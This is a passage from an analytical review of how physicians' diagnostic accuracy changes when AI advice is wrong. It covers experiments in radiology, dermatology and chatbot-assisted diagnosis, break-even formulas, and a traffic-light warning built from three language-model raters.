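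| Supporting the AI | Looked for evidence that fitted the AI's diagnosis | The AI was wrong |
| Explaining away | Looked for a reason why the AI had made an error | The AI was right |
| Active consideration | Tested both diagnoses against all the evidence | Rarely |

Only the last of these reactions works whether the AI is right or wrong. The success of the others depends on who happened to be right, even when the physician puts in some effort. One participant who had seen several signs of COPD read the AI's "NO COPD" and settled on emphysema, a type of lung damage that is often part of COPD. This diagnosis seemed to fit both the scan and the AI's advice, but it could have kept the patient from getting treatment for COPD. Another participant wrongly decided that the software had displayed the scan incorrectly. This person was right to reject the advice, but the same reasoning could have led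 them to reject correct advice.

People who explained away the AI's advice were about as confident as those who carefully weighed both diagnoses, so confidence did not reliably show how well someone had reasoned.

Novices often built their first diagnosis on the AI's recommendation, or switched to it because they doubted themselves. The experienced radiologists first recognised patterns in the scan, and none started from the recommendation. When they adopted a wrong recommendation, they usually did so later, by finding a diagnosis that seemed to fit both the patterns and the recommendation. They also ignored the AI more often than novices did, including when it was right.

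### What experience cost and what it saved

The study's appendix gives accuracy by level of experience. The novices in the table are the 47 who took part in the main version of the experiment.

| | Medical students | First-year physicians | Experienced radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 26 | 21 | 12 |
| Correct without AI | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Correct with right advice | 87% | 95% | 83% |
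| Correct with wrong advice | 46% | 65% | 67% |
| Loss from wrong advice | 35 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| Gain from right advice | 6 points | 23 points | 0 points |

The experienced radiologists were the most accurate group when given wrong advice, but they lost more accuracy from it than the first-year physicians did and gained none from correct advice. By the break-even formula, they would therefore break even only with an AI that is never wrong.

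With only 12 radiologists, one answer changes the group's accuracy by about 8 percentage points. Ten were right without AI, ten with right advice and eight with wrong advice, so the loss amounts to two correct answers. None of the differences between the experienced radiologists and the novices was significant. The losses are probably also underestimated for all three groups, because only the readings with AI included the table of measurements, which always favoured the right diagnosis.

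The design of the experiment may partly explain why the experienced radiologists tended to ignore the AI. Eight of the 12 saw its recommendation only after they had looked at the scan and the measurements, whereas most novices saw everything at once. Jussupow and colleagues found that participants at every level of experience ignored the AI much more often when the recommendation came last. Radiologists who form their own opinion before seeing the AI's output may therefore be better protected from its errors, as Pesapane hopes, but also less likely to accept its corrections.

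*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) found a similar disadvantage to experience. It tested examiners on Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. In 16% of all cases, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and gave a wrong diagnosis. When the AI was right, experts were more likely than non-experts to change a correct first answer to a wrong one, and less likely to change a wrong answer to the right one (p = 0.042 for both). Stubbornness does not easily explain the first of these results, because the AI had agreed with the experts' original answer.

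### Newer studies of AI errors outside breast imaging

The clearest evidence that experience protects readers comes from the brain-scan experiment, in which the AI's false alarms changed the ratings of inexperienced readers but not those of very experienced ones. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also reports what the nine readers recommended. Each group of three readers assessed ten scans on which a commercial tool had marked a harmless structure as a possible aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. The inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times with the tool and 9 times when they read the same scans without it. The very experienced readers recommended one 6 times with the tool and 8 times without it.

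The inexperienced readers also gained the most from the tool. Across all 20 scans, the share of real aneurysms they found rose from 69% to 100%, while the very experienced readers already found 94% without AI. The share of patients the inexperienced readers correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although the group was so small that this drop could be due to chance. Relying on the tool was reasonable for them, but it meant unnecessary scans.

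Two radiologists said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up the tool's findings even if they doubted there was an aneurysm, so readers who recognise a false alarm may still act on it. The tool did not miss any of the aneurysms the researchers included, so the experiment can't show whether experience protects readers when the AI misses one.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 student radiographers with 40 qualified ones. Radiographers take X-rays, and some also interpret them. Each participant checked three examinations of arms, hands or fingers for signs of injury or disease, first without AI and then with an AI's heatmap and verdict. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. If both groups saw wrong verdicts about equally often, these figures imply that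 the qualified radiographers' accuracy did not fall on average.

This supports the idea that training protects people, but the AI was unusually poor. It was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the pool, although it had done well on laboratory data, and participants' trust in it declined during the study. Qualified radiographers may find it easier to dismiss a tool that is often wrong.

### What reviews of many studies add

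*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, identified 34 studies that considered clinicians' expertise. Nine found that AI improved experts' and non-experts' performance by a similar amount, six found a larger improvement for non-experts, and two found a larger one for experts. The studies defined experts differently. One used attending physicians, for example, and another used subspecialists.

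Studies of whether experts follow AI less often have also had mixed results. In the 2025 version of the same review, four studies found that experts agreed with the AI less often than novices, and seven found no clear relationship. Agreeing less often helps only when the AI is wrong, so even a consistent result would not show that expertise protects people.

Reviews of fracture detection mostly find that AI narrows the gap between non-experts and experts. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (2026) reports that trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally gain the most from AI but still do not match experts. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that junior clinicians using AI were less accurate than senior clinicians using it. The difference was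 statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for the type of scan (p = 0.005, compared with 0.165 without the adjustment).

Pooled averages like these combine the cases the AI got right with those it got wrong, so they can't show who resists the AI's errors. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025), which combined 23 studies, has the same limitation. With AI, clinicians detected 79% of cancers instead of 66%, and correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer instead of 82%. Clinicians could match these averages and still be misled by nearly every wrong prediction if wrong predictions were rare.

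A similar confusion appears in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), a study of AI for finding collapsed lungs. Emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases with AI, which the researchers take as a sign that experience is not a sufficient safeguard. The improvement shows that experienced physicians miss many subtle cases on their own, but not how well they perform when the AI is wrong.

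### Which findings depend on the AI system

Much of this evidence involves old AI systems or no AI. The suggestions in the 2021 chest X-ray experiment came from people, and the researchers made up the COPD recommendations. These experiments measured how physicians respond to advice they believe is reliable, so better software doesn't make the results obsolete. Better software does change how often physicians receive wrong advice, and therefore how much harm the same response causes.

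In *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025), three inexperienced residents reviewed children's X-rays with and without AI. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandon a right one in 1.5%, raising their accuracy from 87.5% to about 90%. The study had no experienced readers for comparison, but its results suggest that beginners can benefit overall from a good tool that sometimes misleads them.

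The form of the advice has also changed since the study by Yu and colleagues, in which the AI gave only probabilities and did not show where on the X-ray a finding was. They suggest that explanations or detailed written reports might help radiologists identify inaccurate predictions. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent text has the opposite effect, because it can sound more certain than the underlying prediction, but found no study that had tested this directly.

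## Skin lesions and AI advice that points the wrong way

Many experiments on mammograms and chest X-rays couldn't measure how much wrong advice reduced accuracy, because they had no unaided readings of the same images. Two large experiments on skin lesions avoided this problem by having participants give their own diagnosis before they saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. The earlier experiment included general practitioners, residents and dermatologists. The later one tested only dermatologists, but its published counts show exactly how many right answers they gave up after wrong advice.

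### Who gained from good advice

For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. The researchers grouped them by experience with dermatoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument. The 49 least experienced had used it for less than a year, and the 15 most experienced for more than ten. Everyone also took short tests so the researchers could check whether their reported experience matched their skill.

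In each round, participants diagnosed 28 images of pigmented lesions, four for each of seven diagnoses, such as melanoma or an ordinary mole. The AI was a neural network that classified 80% of a standard test set correctly. When participants saw its probability for each of the seven diagnoses, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Accuracy did not rise when they instead saw only the probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses.

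People with less experience tended to gain more, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gains. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* (Krakowski, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a later meta-analysis, also found that clinicians at all levels can benefit and that those with limited experience benefit most.

The most experienced group gained from the AI's advice only on diagnoses they were unsure of. Tschandl and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the person gave it faster than their own average. Experts gained about 13 points on their slower answers and nothing on their faster ones, which were usually right already. The researchers therefore suggest that experts ignore the AI when they feel confident.

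That rule would protect experts from many AI errors, but they didn't follow it consistently. When the network's diagnosis contradicted one they were confident in, experts still switched about 30% of the time, though there were so few experts that the true figure could be anywhere from 14% to 45%. When they were not confident, they switched 54% of the time. The least experienced participants tended to accept advice that contradicted their diagnosis even when they were confident.

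### Swapped probabilities

To see how a faulty AI would affect diagnoses, the researchers ran a second experiment with 155 participants. Each round included seven images with the network's real probabilities and two with altered ones. If the network had favoured the correct diagnosis for one of these two, the researchers switched the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis had the highest.

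The median participant's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the AI's real probabilities and fell by 6.3 points with the altered ones. In *Human and artificial intelligence make a great team*, a blog post about the study, Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler write that "novices and experts alike" did worse with the faulty AI than with no AI.

The experiment shows that experts are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that they are as susceptible as novices. The article charts the results for five levels of experience, but its text doesn't report the loss at each level or any test of whether the losses differed. Only 14 participants had more than ten years of experience, and each round had just two altered images, so even a large difference between novices and experts could have been hard to detect.

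The altered probabilities may also have been more misleading than a real network's errors. Participants usually kept a diagnosis that the AI disagreed with only if the AI ranked it second or third. When a real network is wrong, it may well rank the right diagnosis second. But if the researchers only swapped two probabilities, the right diagnosis received the probability of a random wrong one, which would often have been close to zero. In that case, an experienced reader who checked the AI's second choice for support would not have found the right diagnosis there.

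In another respect, the experiment was gentler than a real fault would be, because it mixed altered images with ordinary ones, whereas a fault in a deployed system could affect one patient after another. The chess experiment that Liu reanalysed is closer to such a fault, because its adviser suddenly became much worse. The moves people first chose on their own stayed about as good as before, but their final moves got much worse. Of the 48 people whose earlier play was good enough to serve as a baseline, only about four had returned to 90% of that baseline by the last five positions.

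### Newer systems and unplanned errors

The network in the 2020 experiment is now old, and it made many unplanned errors on images from outside its test set. Tschandl and colleagues ran it on photographs that patients had taken of their own lesions, some of which were poor in quality or showed lesion types missing from its training data. It correctly diagnosed 53.9% of them, compared with 76.2% of the standard images.

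Newer models do better on everyday cases. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that, in one comparison, an early network was right 56.7% of the time and a recent model 72.2%. Physicians with more than ten years of experience scored 74.2%, and those with less than three years 68.2%, according to HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*. A newcomer who copied the recent model on every case would gain 4 percentage points, while an expert would lose 2. Neither article reports whether physicians adopted the model's mistakes.

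A better model doesn't necessarily give physicians more accurate labels, because hospitals may prefer an overcautious one. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* followed the first 1,230 lesions that specialist clinics saw after an AI had assessed them. The AI detected most cancers, but its diagnosis matched the laboratory's in only 28.6% of cases. This is partly deliberate. The system may label a lesion as melanoma when it is 95% likely to be a harmless mole, because missing a melanoma is much worse than checking a mole. Dermatologists who use it must routinely overrule its labels, nearly always to dismiss false alarms. That practice may not help them catch a cancer that the AI calls harmless.

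Some AI assistants now give written answers instead of probabilities. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered questions before and after an AI assistant called CORA showed them an answer with cited sources. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years of experience after residency. The 46 physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 answers, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

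The physicians kept 498 of their 521 right answers, or 96%. This figure probably overstates how well they resisted wrong advice, because CORA probably agreed with most of those answers. If, for illustration, CORA was wrong on 15% of the questions and the physicians were as accurate on those as on the rest, they would have received wrong advice on only about 78 of the questions they had first answered correctly. The 23 reversals would then mean that they gave up about 29% of those 78 right answers.

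### The dermatologists in the stress test

Liu's dermatology figures come from an experiment by Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), reported in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*. The researchers recruited 223 dermatologists with 0 to 50 years of experience, most of them through the professional association of German dermatologists.

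Each dermatologist rated 24 images of lesions on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), then saw a simulated AI's rating and could change their own. They knew the AI was supposed to be 80% accurate, but not which of its ratings were wrong. It was wrong on five images. The researchers counted a rating as correct if it was above 60 for a malignant lesion or no higher than 40 for a benign one, so a rating near the middle always counted as wrong.

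The published counts allow a complete before-and-after comparison.

| | Number of ratings | Right before advice | Right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | 1,115 | 569 (51.0%) | 490 (43.9%) |
| Right advice | 4,237 | 2,853 (67.3%) | 2,986 (70.5%) |
| All | 5,352 | 3,422 (63.9%) | 3,476 (64.9%) |

Wrong advice lowered the dermatologists' accuracy by 7.1 percentage points, and right advice raised it by 3.1. With those effects, the AI would have to be right about 70% of the time, or 7.1 ÷ (7.1 + 3.1), for its advice to break even. The simulated AI was right 79% of the time, and the dermatologists gained one point overall.

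### From relative self-reliance to loss

A person can lose accuracy to wrong advice only by giving up answers that were right. The loss is therefore roughly the starting accuracy on the misleading cases multiplied by the share of right answers abandoned, which is 1 minus relative self-reliance:

loss ≈ unaided accuracy × (1 − relative self-reliance)

Liu's art figures come from Küper and Krämer's *Psychological traits and appropriate reliance*, in which participants with an average age of about 30 assigned pictures to art periods.

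| | Dermatology | Art |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 223 | 244 |
| Right before wrong advice | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Share of right answers abandoned | 15% | 33% |
| Loss according to the formula | 7.6 points | 17.1 points |
| Right after wrong advice | 43.9% | 34.0% |
| Actual loss | 7.1 points | 17.2 points |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.10 | 0.31 |

The formula is slightly off for dermatology for two reasons. First, Liu averaged relative self-reliance across people, so someone with one right answer to keep counts as much as someone with five. When all the answers are pooled, the dermatologists kept 487 of 569 right answers, or 85.6%, for a loss of 7.3 points. Second, they changed three wrong answers to right ones after wrong advice, which reduces the loss to 7.1 points.

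Both groups started at about 51%, so almost all of the 10-point difference in loss comes from how often they abandoned right answers. But 51% was unusually low for the dermatologists, who were right on 67% of the other images. Küper and colleagues chose the five misleading images at random and acknowledge that this may have made difficulty uneven. If the dermatologists had started at 67% on the misleading images and abandoned the same 14% of their right answers, they would have lost almost 10 points.

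### Resisting advice without telling good from bad

Dermatologists seem to have kept more of their right answers mostly because they seldom changed their minds, rather than because they recognised bad advice. They gave up a right answer 14% of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it, but corrected a wrong answer only 10% of the time when the AI rightly contradicted it. Someone who could tell good advice from bad would correct wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

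The scoring exaggerates this result somewhat. A rating of a malignant lesion counts as correct only if it is above 60, so a dermatologist who starts at 65 becomes wrong by moving the slider five points towards a wrong suggestion, while one who starts at 30 has to move more than 30 points towards a right suggestion to become correct. Küper and colleagues also measured how far people moved the slider. By that measure, the dermatologists followed right advice more than wrong advice, by a statistically significant but very small margin. They seem to have had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, though not enough to explain their high relative self-reliance.

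The art participants were no better than the dermatologists at telling right advice from wrong. They gave up 33% of their right answers after wrong advice and corrected 31% of their wrong answers after right advice. The main difference is that the dermatologists changed their answers much less often, whether or not they should have.

Because of this reluctance, the dermatologists kept 1,245 wrong answers after the AI had given them the right one, while they gave up only 82 right answers after wrong advice. They were right on 65% of the images, but would have been right on 79% if they had copied the AI every time. In a real clinic, however, a dermatologist would have good reason to doubt that a tool's advertised accuracy applies to their own patients.

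### Why the comparison can't credit expertise

The dermatology and art groups differed in more than expertise. The dermatologists were on average 14 years older than the art participants and reported less trust in the AI. They were also judging possible cancers, where a mistake in their usual work could have serious consequences. Küper and colleagues list expertise, lower trust and higher stakes as possible reasons for the dermatologists' caution. The dermatologists might have resisted the AI's advice just as much when judging art periods, where they have no special expertise.

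The tasks differed too. Advice about a skin lesion may be easier or harder to check than advice about a painting, whoever is checking it. To separate expertise from the task, researchers would need people with different levels of knowledge to judge the same images with the same wrong advice. For example, art historians could take the art test, or general practitioners could take the dermatology test.

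Comparing dermatologists with one another avoids some of these problems. Küper and colleagues found that those with more years of experience had higher relative self-reliance and lower relative AI reliance, partly because they trusted the AI less. Experts can be misled less often than others without being immune, so this result is consistent with the finding by Tschandl and colleagues that experts are also misled, although Küper and colleagues describe the two as contradictory.

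The part of experience's effect that came through lower trust was also tiny. If the researchers entered experience in years, ten more years would raise relative self-reliance by about one percentage point through lower trust, which would raise accuracy on the misleading images by about half a point. The rest of the effect could be larger.

Dermatologists with more than five years of experience were about as accurate as those with five or fewer, both before and after the advice. Accuracy rose from 64.1% to 65.2% in the more experienced group and from 63.5% to 64.3% in the less experienced group. These averages cover all 24 images, but the data are public, so anyone could calculate how much accuracy each group lost on the five images with wrong advice. The 62 less experienced dermatologists would provide about 310 ratings of those images, enough to detect a large difference but probably not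 a small one.

### Specialists and generalists

The dermatology data can't be split into specialists and generalists, because Küper and colleagues recruited only people with a background in dermatology. Tschandl and colleagues included general practitioners but reported the effects of faulty advice by years of dermatoscopy experience, not by profession.

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and Daneshjou (2024) describe an experiment with 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary-care physicians. According to The Hospitalist (2024), the dermatologists were right 38% of the time without AI and the primary-care physicians 19%. AI raised accuracy by 33% among dermatologists and by 69% among primary-care physicians.

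If these are relative increases, the dermatologists' accuracy rose from 38% to about 51% and the primary-care physicians' from 19% to about 32%. Both groups would then have gained about 13 points, and the primary-care physicians' relative increase would be twice as large only because they started at half the accuracy. Even with AI, they would have been less accurate than dermatologists without it.

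Those averages combine right and wrong advice. Matthew Groh told MIT Media Lab, for its article *Doctors have more difficulty diagnosing disease*, that physicians whose own diagnosis is right are "pretty good at not taking AI advice when the AI is wrong". He was describing high relative self-reliance among physicians in general, and the article gives no figure for either profession. He also suggested that primary-care physicians may not know when to rule out a disease, because they know less about how it looks on different shades of skin. Such a physician would find it hard to reject a wrong suggestion.

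*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, provides a little evidence on how general practitioners react to AI advice. They placed a lot of trust in the results of a fictitious AI that assessed skin lesions. Correct results made them more accurate and more confident on straightforward cases. When the AI was wrong, their confidence in their final decision did not change, which the researchers think may mean that the advice had not fully convinced them.

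## Physicians shown flawed ChatGPT diagnoses

In most of the image-reading studies, the AI gave a category or a probability. A chatbot gives physicians a written diagnosis with reasons, much as GPT-4 gave the BCG consultants a written recommendation. In summer 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested whether physicians would repeat errors from such advice in their own diagnoses. Besides their medical knowledge, the physicians had two possible safeguards: 20 hours of training in using AI and the option not to look at the advice.

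### Errors in three cases out of six

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports results for 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan. All had an MBBS, the equivalent of an American MD. Their AI training had covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically.

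Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult conventional diagnostic resources and a recommendation from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive recommendations without planted errors and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. About 70% of the participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

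According to the trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers wanted the errors to be subtle and clinically significant, but ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. In a hypothetical case, a patient has sudden, tearing chest pain and a different blood pressure in each arm, which suggests a tear in the aorta. A flawed recommendation might diagnose a heart attack, list the patient's risk factors for one, and leave out the blood pressure. A physician who knows what the blood pressure difference means could catch the error, but only by rereading the vignette.

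Participants had to list three possible diagnoses with findings for and against each, choose the most likely one, and propose up to three next steps. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, another copy of the registration, lists 18 points for the best top diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative, and 1 for most other items. The top diagnosis is worth 18 of the 30 points if each of the three diagnoses can earn one point for supporting findings and one for opposing findings.

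An earlier plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) gave the top diagnosis only 2 points. The higher weight was already in place while the trial was recruiting, so the researchers did not pick it after seeing the final results. But with that weight, the "diagnostic reasoning" score mostly measures whether the physician got the diagnosis right.

| | Advice without planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
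|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points |
| Score for top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points |

The raw gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The adjusted gap comes from a statistical model that also accounts for other influences on the score. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, but with only 22 people in each, one group can easily end up with somewhat stronger physicians. The adjustment widened both gaps, so the model estimated that the physicians with flawed advice would have scored a little higher than the others if everyone had received the same advice. The change is small compared with the uncertainty in either the raw or adjusted gap. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted gap in reasoning scores runs from 8.3 to 19.7 points.

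All these figures are averages over six cases, and the two groups received equally good advice on three of them. If the planted errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was twice the average. Physicians' raw scores for their top diagnosis would then be about 62% when the advice was wrong and 90.5% when it was right, a gap of about 29 points. The gap on the flawed cases could be smaller if physicians who noticed an error also distrusted the good advice.

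The physicians who never opened the recommendations can't have been influenced by the errors in them. If they made up 30% of the group, the 29-point gap came entirely from the other 70%, among whom it would have been about 41 points.

### How much of the gap was harm

Apart from chance, the groups differed only in whether their advice contained planted errors, so the errors caused the gap. The errors lowered the physicians' scores even though the physicians were licensed, had AI training and were free to ignore ChatGPT. The researchers attribute this to automation bias.

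The trial can't establish that explanation because it had no group working without AI. As in the 2023 mammogram experiment, the gap combines the benefit of correct advice with the harm from wrong advice.

The table shows how the gap between the raw estimates for the top diagnosis, 62% and 90.5%, would split at different levels of unaided accuracy.

| Unaided accuracy on the flawed cases | Loss from wrong advice | Gain from right advice | Break-even accuracy |
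|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 3 points | 26 points | 11% |
| 75% | 13 points | 16 points | 46% |
| 85% | 23 points | 6 points | 81% |

In the first row, ChatGPT would be worth consulting even if it were usually wrong, while in the last row it would have to be right in about four out of five cases. The trial's results fit all three rows equally well.

The first row is the least plausible because it would require the physicians to accept correct advice readily enough to gain 26 points from it while rejecting nearly all the wrong advice. People who are that open to advice usually accept some bad advice too, so the errors probably led an unknown number of physicians to miss a diagnosis they would have reached alone.

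A third group that diagnosed the same six patients using only conventional resources would have settled the question. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had used such a group in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* to test whether a language model helps physicians in family, internal and emergency medicine.

### An earlier trial that measured the loss

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did measure how clinicians performed without AI. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or the lung disease COPD was to be the cause.

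Clinicians first assessed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six patients with an AI's predictions. Three of these predictions came from a standard model, and three came from a model that the researchers had biased to repeat the same kind of mistake, such as diagnosing pneumonia too often in one age group.

Regulators had called for AI models to explain their predictions so that clinicians could catch errors. To test this safeguard, the researchers also showed about half the clinicians explanations based on the X-ray image.

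| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of clinicians | 231 | 226 |
| Change in accuracy with the standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Change in accuracy with the biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model lowered accuracy about four times as much as the standard model raised it. By the break-even formula, the model would have to behave like the standard one for about 80% of patients (11.3 ÷ 14.2) for its advice to improve the overall accuracy of clinicians who see no explanations. With explanations, the threshold falls to about 67%.

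Explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the improvement may not be real. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not help clinicians recognise a biased model. They tested only image-based explanations, so written ones might work differently.

One possible reason for the failure is that using an explanation takes the same knowledge as making the diagnosis. If the software highlights the base of the left lung, a clinician can see which area the diagnosis was based on but still has to decide whether the shadow there is pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart. None of the participants were recruited as radiologists. In the later chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, marks on the image did help non-specialist physicians, but all the advice in that experiment was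 right.

The trial can't easily show whether stronger clinicians lost less accuracy. Each of the 457 clinicians assessed only two patients without AI, which is enough to estimate their average accuracy but far too little to rank them by skill. Comparing professions would be a better test, since physicians train for much longer than physician assistants, but the reported losses are averages over all three professions.

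### A traffic light beside the advice

Another possible safeguard is software that warns physicians when AI advice looks doubtful. The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in AI and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time the advice for both groups contained deliberate errors in three of six vignettes, and physicians could again choose whether to consult it. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw a two-part warning.

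The first part displayed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind physicians that it makes mistakes. The second part showed a numerical rating and a coloured light for the particular recommendation. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers planned to have three language models each rate their confidence in the recommendation and to use the average to choose the colour.

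| Light | Average confidence of the three models | What the physician should do |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's usual accuracy | Check the recommendation especially carefully |
| Orange | At or above its usual accuracy, but below 100% | Stay alert |
| Green | 100% | Still heed the standard safety warning |

Suppose ChatGPT is right 80% of the time. Ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% average 85%, so the light is orange. Ratings of 90%, 60% and 30% average 60%, so it is red. Averaging can hide a low rating from one model. If two models give ratings of 100%, the light turns red only if the third gives a rating below 40%. If the third gives 50%, the average is 83% and the light is orange, even though a 50% rating means the recommendation is as likely to be wrong as right.

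Physicians who saw the warning scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who didn't (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on those cases. Over all six cases, the planted errors in the 2025 trial had lowered the same kind of score by 14 points, so the warning may have offset about half of that loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT and the second had no group with error-free advice. It is also unclear whether the light or the accuracy figure caused the gain, since the same physicians saw both.

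### Errors that the models share

The light depends on the rating models detecting errors that the physician misses. They were probably well placed to do so in the trial because the researchers had planted the errors, and a model that would have diagnosed the patient correctly can often detect that an altered recommendation doesn't fit.

Errors that ChatGPT makes by itself are different, because they usually mean that something about the case made the wrong diagnosis seem likely. According to the registration, the three raters were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, which also produced the advice. GPT-5.1 may well rate its own mistake as correct. If its confidence is 100% and ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%, the other two raters' confidence must average less than 70% for the light to turn red.

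Claude and Gemini could make the same mistake, since developers train language models on much of the same text. If that text usually describes a rare disease with one typical symptom, all three models might overlook the disease in a patient without that symptom. This problem also limits the "judge agents" that the BCG researchers recommended.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ChatGPT misdiagnoses 100 of 1,000 patients. If the raters recognise 80 of those errors, physicians see an orange or green light on 20 wrong diagnoses. If the raters make most of the same mistakes as ChatGPT and recognise only 30, physicians see orange or green on 70. A physician who has learned to relax when the light isn't red might check those 70 patients less carefully than with no light. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who knew that an adviser had been right four times in a row were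 more likely to give up a correct answer when the adviser was wrong.

The researchers designed the light to limit false reassurance. Green requires complete confidence from all three models, so most errors that the raters miss would probably get an orange light, which still signals caution. But most correct recommendations would probably get one too, and a physician who sees orange for nearly every patient has little reason to examine any particular case more closely.

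A fair test of the signal would use cases that the current ChatGPT gets wrong on its own. Finding such cases is harder than writing planted errors, as the BCG researchers learned when designing the Kleding case.

### What a warning leaves to the physician

A red light marks a recommendation as doubtful but doesn't provide the correct diagnosis. A physician who heeds the warning has to make the diagnosis some other way, so its value depends on what the physician knows.

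The break-even calculation can be extended to show this. As before, U is a person's unaided accuracy, R and W are their accuracy with right and wrong advice, and p is how often the AI is right. Let f be the share of wrong recommendations that the signal flags, and g the share of right recommendations that it flags by mistake. Assume that a person who sees a warning ignores the advice and does as well as they would have done alone. The warning then changes accuracy by:

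(1 − p) × f × (U − W) − p × g × (R − U)

The first term is what the person regains when the signal flags wrong advice, and the second is what they lose when it flags right advice. In the invented example at the start, the novice and the expert both lose 20 points from wrong advice, while the novice gains 40 points from right advice and the expert gains 15. Suppose the signal flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones.

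| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy if the AI is right on 50% of cases | +4 points | +6.5 points |
| Change in accuracy if the AI is right on 80% of cases | −3.2 points | +0.8 points |

When the AI is right 80% of the time, the same warning signal slightly helps the expert but harms the novice, who depended more on the advice and so loses more from each false warning. A warning signal is therefore a poor replacement for domain expertise, because acting on it takes expertise. Real users would probably still give some weight to advice with a warning, which would reduce both the benefit and the harm.

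The example also suggests that the 2026 trial may overstate the benefit in practice. The researchers planted errors in half the recommendations, so there were many errors to catch and few correct recommendations to wrongly warn against. False warnings would matter more with a more accurate AI.

### AI training and general scepticism

AI-literacy training might protect people in a similar way, by making them check more. All the physicians in both trials had the training, so neither trial can show how much it helped. The 2025 results show that errors still had a large effect after 20 hours of training, though the physicians might have done even worse without it. At BCG, where researchers assigned training at random, the half-hour overview of prompting didn't remove the harm from GPT-4's mistake.

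The formula for warning signals shows why teaching people to be more sceptical may not be enough. Suppose training makes people disregard an extra share s of the AI's recommendations, whether they are right or wrong. Then f and g both equal s, and accuracy changes by:

s × [(1 − p) × (U − W) − p × (R − U)]

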